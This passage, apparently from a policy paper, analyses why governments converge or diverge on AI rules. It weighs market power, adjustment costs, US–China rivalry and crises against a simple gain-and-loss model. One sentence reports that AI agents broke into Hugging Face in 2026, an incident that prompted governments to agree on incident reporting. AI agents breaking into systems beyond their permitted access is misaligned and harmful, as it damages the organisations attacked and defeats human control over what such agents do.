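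The study gives transparency a strong rating as a concern but information disclosure a weak one as a remedy. Both countries want users to know more about AI systems, but their documents differ on what anyone must reveal. Sunstein described this pattern of people sharing a principle but disagreeing about what it requires. The moderate ratings for watermarking and evaluations also fit the table, because the countries agree on the purpose of each but differ on the content. However, the study measures only shared vocabulary, the lowest step of convergence, and has no category for incident reporting or bans.

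A moderate rating can hide large differences. For registration, the American rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the Chinese rule covers services that could mobilise the public. A popular chatbot running on a small model would therefore belong only in the Chinese register, while a huge model that the public couldn't use would belong only in the American one.

Two of the researchers graded each category separately, then discussed their disagreements to settle on a grade. They did not calculate how often their first grades matched, which is the usual check on whether such categories are clear. That rate would also need correcting for chance. Two readers who each grade a fifth of the categories strong, three-fifths moderate and a fifth weak will match 44 per cent of the time by chance, so a match on 60 per cent would be only 29 per cent of the way from chance to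 perfect agreement. Without a corrected figure, readers should not rely heavily on the distinction between moderate and weak.

The American side of the comparison also depended on one president. Nine documents from the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important was President Biden's executive order of 2023. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, after the researchers had finished their analysis, which ended its requirements for reporting large models and its instructions on red-teaming. American values had not changed that much in nine months, so the study partly measured one administration's preferences. The government stayed interested in testing, though, and by late 2026 the Trump administration had its own voluntary tests for hacking ability and guidance on incidents.

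### Market power

Governments may converge because one market is too large to ignore. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that other governments can copy EU law, or companies can apply EU rules to all their customers because a single product is cheaper to run. This works when companies can't afford to leave the European market and can't easily make a separate version for it. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, met these conditions. California and Brazil passed laws inspired by it, and Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

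In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to have a similar effect, particularly on large American companies with systems that the Act calls high-risk. So far it has had little. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act. This is weak evidence, because most companies would not discuss AI safety in a privacy policy. Other governments' records are stronger evidence. CEPA, a think tank, named Canada and Brazil as the large economies closest to copying the Act. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years.

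One reason may be that companies can limit their compliance to Europe more easily under the AI Act than they could under the GDPR. A company will apply a European rule everywhere only if that costs less than keeping a separate European version of its product. Under the GDPR, a separate version was expensive because a company had to rebuild its databases. Many duties under the AI Act concern documents, which a company can write for Europe alone. If a rule changes the model itself, a separate version could require training a second model, so the EU's code for the most powerful models may yet spread further than the rest of the Act.

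Copying a law also doesn't guarantee the same result. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the AI Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which protect fundamental rights poorly. A country could adopt the Act's text and gain little of the protection the EU wanted.

Unlike the sorting, market power explains whose version of a rule countries copy. Chile's AI bill closely follows the EU's Act, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted, and the four types give no reason to expect Chile to follow the EU instead of the United States. But the European market is the same size for every article of the Act, so its size cannot explain why only some articles have counterparts abroad. The American ban on publishing fake intimate images came more than a year before the EU's own ban. Europe's limits on live facial recognition came first, and few governments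 have followed them.

Drezner makes a broader claim about power, writing in Cato Unbound that agreement among the great powers is "necessary and sufficient" for effective global rules. In 2007 he counted the United States and the EU as the great powers. After the financial crises of the 1990s, both wanted stricter financial standards. Meeting these was costly for banks in developing countries, but the standards went ahead through small clubs where those countries had little say. The sorting counts every country's loss equally, so it would have predicted that many developing countries would stay out. Krasner made a similar point about who gets to set the terms.

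Drezner's theory also fits autonomous weapons. Most states want limits on them, but without the support of Russia and the United States there is still no binding rule. The theory has more trouble explaining why the same powers agree on one layer and not on the next. The United States and the EU both belong to the network that agreed on how to run automated tests, but they disagree about labels on satire. Drezner attributes such differences to "adjustment costs". He writes that these costs were low when the two powers discussed technical internet issues, and they cooperated, but that the costs rose sharply when privacy or free speech was involved. This distinction is much the same as the one the sorting makes.

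### The cost of changing

A simpler explanation is that countries converge where change takes little effort. Schwab and colleagues offer much evidence for this. Four in five of the 144 public bodies they found working on AI existed before they took on AI. Bans are most common where criminal law or online safety law already covered the conduct, so lawmakers only had to amend existing law.

South Korea is a case that cost explains and the sorting does not. Its AI law puts binding duties on the developers of the largest models, which no other country in the sample has done by its own choice. Yet the law has no duty to report serious incidents, although one would expect it to. Korea asks for such reports only in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies, because the financial supervisor already had a system for receiving them.

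Some changes would cost almost nothing and still don't happen. China could add one sentence exempting satire from its labelling measures, and no company would need new software. The sorting explains the refusal as a disagreement over how far people may mock those in power.

Thresholds for computing power are harder for both explanations to account for. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the company may argue otherwise. Korea sets the figure at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ would therefore normally face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's. Either government could easily change its figure, but neither has much reason to, because a company can satisfy both by following the stricter rule, just as it can with reporting deadlines. Developers would probably object to a lower figure in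 Korea, since it could raise their compliance costs.

### Rivalry

Competition between the United States and China may block even harmless rules. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that this competition has stalled global talks. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

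Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, distinguish two obstacles. The first is distrust between states with no government above them, which is worse for AI because states see it as a source of military and economic advantage. The second is the weakness of the institutions that ought to reduce this distrust. They note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, although the EU restricts facial recognition while China allows systems that recognise ethnicity. They add that by early 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO on carrying it out.

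Rivalry is the most natural explanation for China's absence from the network of testing institutes. The sorting doesn't explain it, at least for the network's early tests of arithmetic and reading, which were hardly sensitive.

But the two rivals have reached some agreements. At their September summit, they agreed on the channel for AI incidents and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the planned talks on AI the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Agreeing on a term does not settle its definition, but total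 rivalry would have prevented even this agreement. The sorting predicts a channel between rivals, because both lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack.

Rivalry also doesn't explain disputes between friends. Britain and the EU are not strategic rivals, but London's police scan faces in crowds to find shoplifters, a practice EU law does not allow.

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that the attention to Washington and Beijing hides what other governments are doing. They examined 327 documents from four groups, including the African Union and APEC, a forum for Pacific economies to which both the United States and China belong. All four groups gave priority to the same ten themes, but these are as broad as gender equality and the digital economy, so the overlap is weak evidence of agreement on rules. Their argument that rules need not match is more of a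 challenge. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new systems, while ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, asks for safeguards when companies deploy them. If both methods work, the countries lose little by keeping different rules, so a lack of convergence may not be a failure.

### Accidents

Some agreements seem to depend more on when they are negotiated than on what the rule requires. Chatham House compares how governments responded to three crises. The financial crash of 2008 hit all the major economies at once, officials understood how it was spreading, and institutions already existed to deal with it. New international rules on bank capital followed. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led Britain to reorganise its response to cyber-attacks but produced few international rules. COVID-19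 killed over 7 million people by official counts, but governments still blamed one another and left key parts of their later agreement non-binding. Chatham House therefore treats a crisis as an opportunity that soon passes. It chose the three crises because they differed, so the comparison cannot show how often a crisis leads to an agreement.

Timing explains why governments acted on incidents in autumn 2026, while the sorting can't explain this. The OECD's form had been ready since early 2025, but governments reached that autumn's agreements only after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Similarly, EU lawmakers added a ban on sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal.

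The sorting does better at predicting what governments agreed to. They responded to the breach with channels, shared terms and voluntary guidance, but did not change the thresholds and penalties in their laws. Similarly, within months of Chernobyl they agreed on what to report about a reactor accident but exempted accidents involving nuclear weapons. An accident can also change nothing, as happened after a ruthenium cloud spread over Europe in 2017.

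### Putting the rivals into the model

Most of these explanations fit into the two-number model. The cost of changing is part of d, the switching loss. So are Drezner's adjustment costs, the one factor his theory depends on, according to a reply to him in Cato Unbound (2007). A large market raises g, the matching gain, for the countries that sell to it. It can also lower their d, because a similar law at home costs less once their companies follow EU rules for European customers. An accident raises g because officials then want to read each other's reports, and it lowers d for politicians who would be embarrassed to defend the old rule.

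To account for rivalry, suppose that each country subtracts from its own result a fraction w of its rival's gain. A country that adopts the other's rule gets g − d, and the rival gets g. The first country will therefore adopt the rule only if g − d − wg is above zero, that is, if d is less than (1 − w)g. With g = 3 and w = 0.5, it refuses once d passes 1.5, while a country indifferent to its rival's gain would refuse only once d passes 3. A channel that might prevent a war could have a g of 100, and with the same w, even a loss of 40 would be acceptable.

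The sorting now covers all its competitors, but this should not count as a success, because a model that can absorb any explanation is hard to refute. For example, two different sets of numbers can explain why there is no common format for marking AI-made files. If g is 1 and d is 3, China keeps its own format because switching would cost too much. If g is 3, d is 1 and w is 0.8, it keeps its own format because rivalry lowers (1 − w)g to 0.6, which is less than d. Since both sets give the same result, we cannot use the result to determine which set is right.

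The model adds something only when its numbers come from separate evidence. Trade figures can help with g, and estimates from software companies can help with part of d. The causes of a high d should also change differently over time. Refitting costs shrink but objections of principle do not, and the effect of an accident should fade as people forget it. A loss that comes from rivalry should depend on who proposed the rule.

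Researchers could write down such a prediction in advance for ISO's draft standard for Content Credentials, the signed format that Western companies favour. If ISO publishes the standard with its contents unchanged and Chinese services adopt it soon after, the main obstacle was probably that the format came from a Western group. If they adopt it only when they next rebuild their systems, the main obstacle was probably cost. If they adopt the signatures but refuse to let users remove identifying details, the format was not the problem, and the value conflict is over anonymity.
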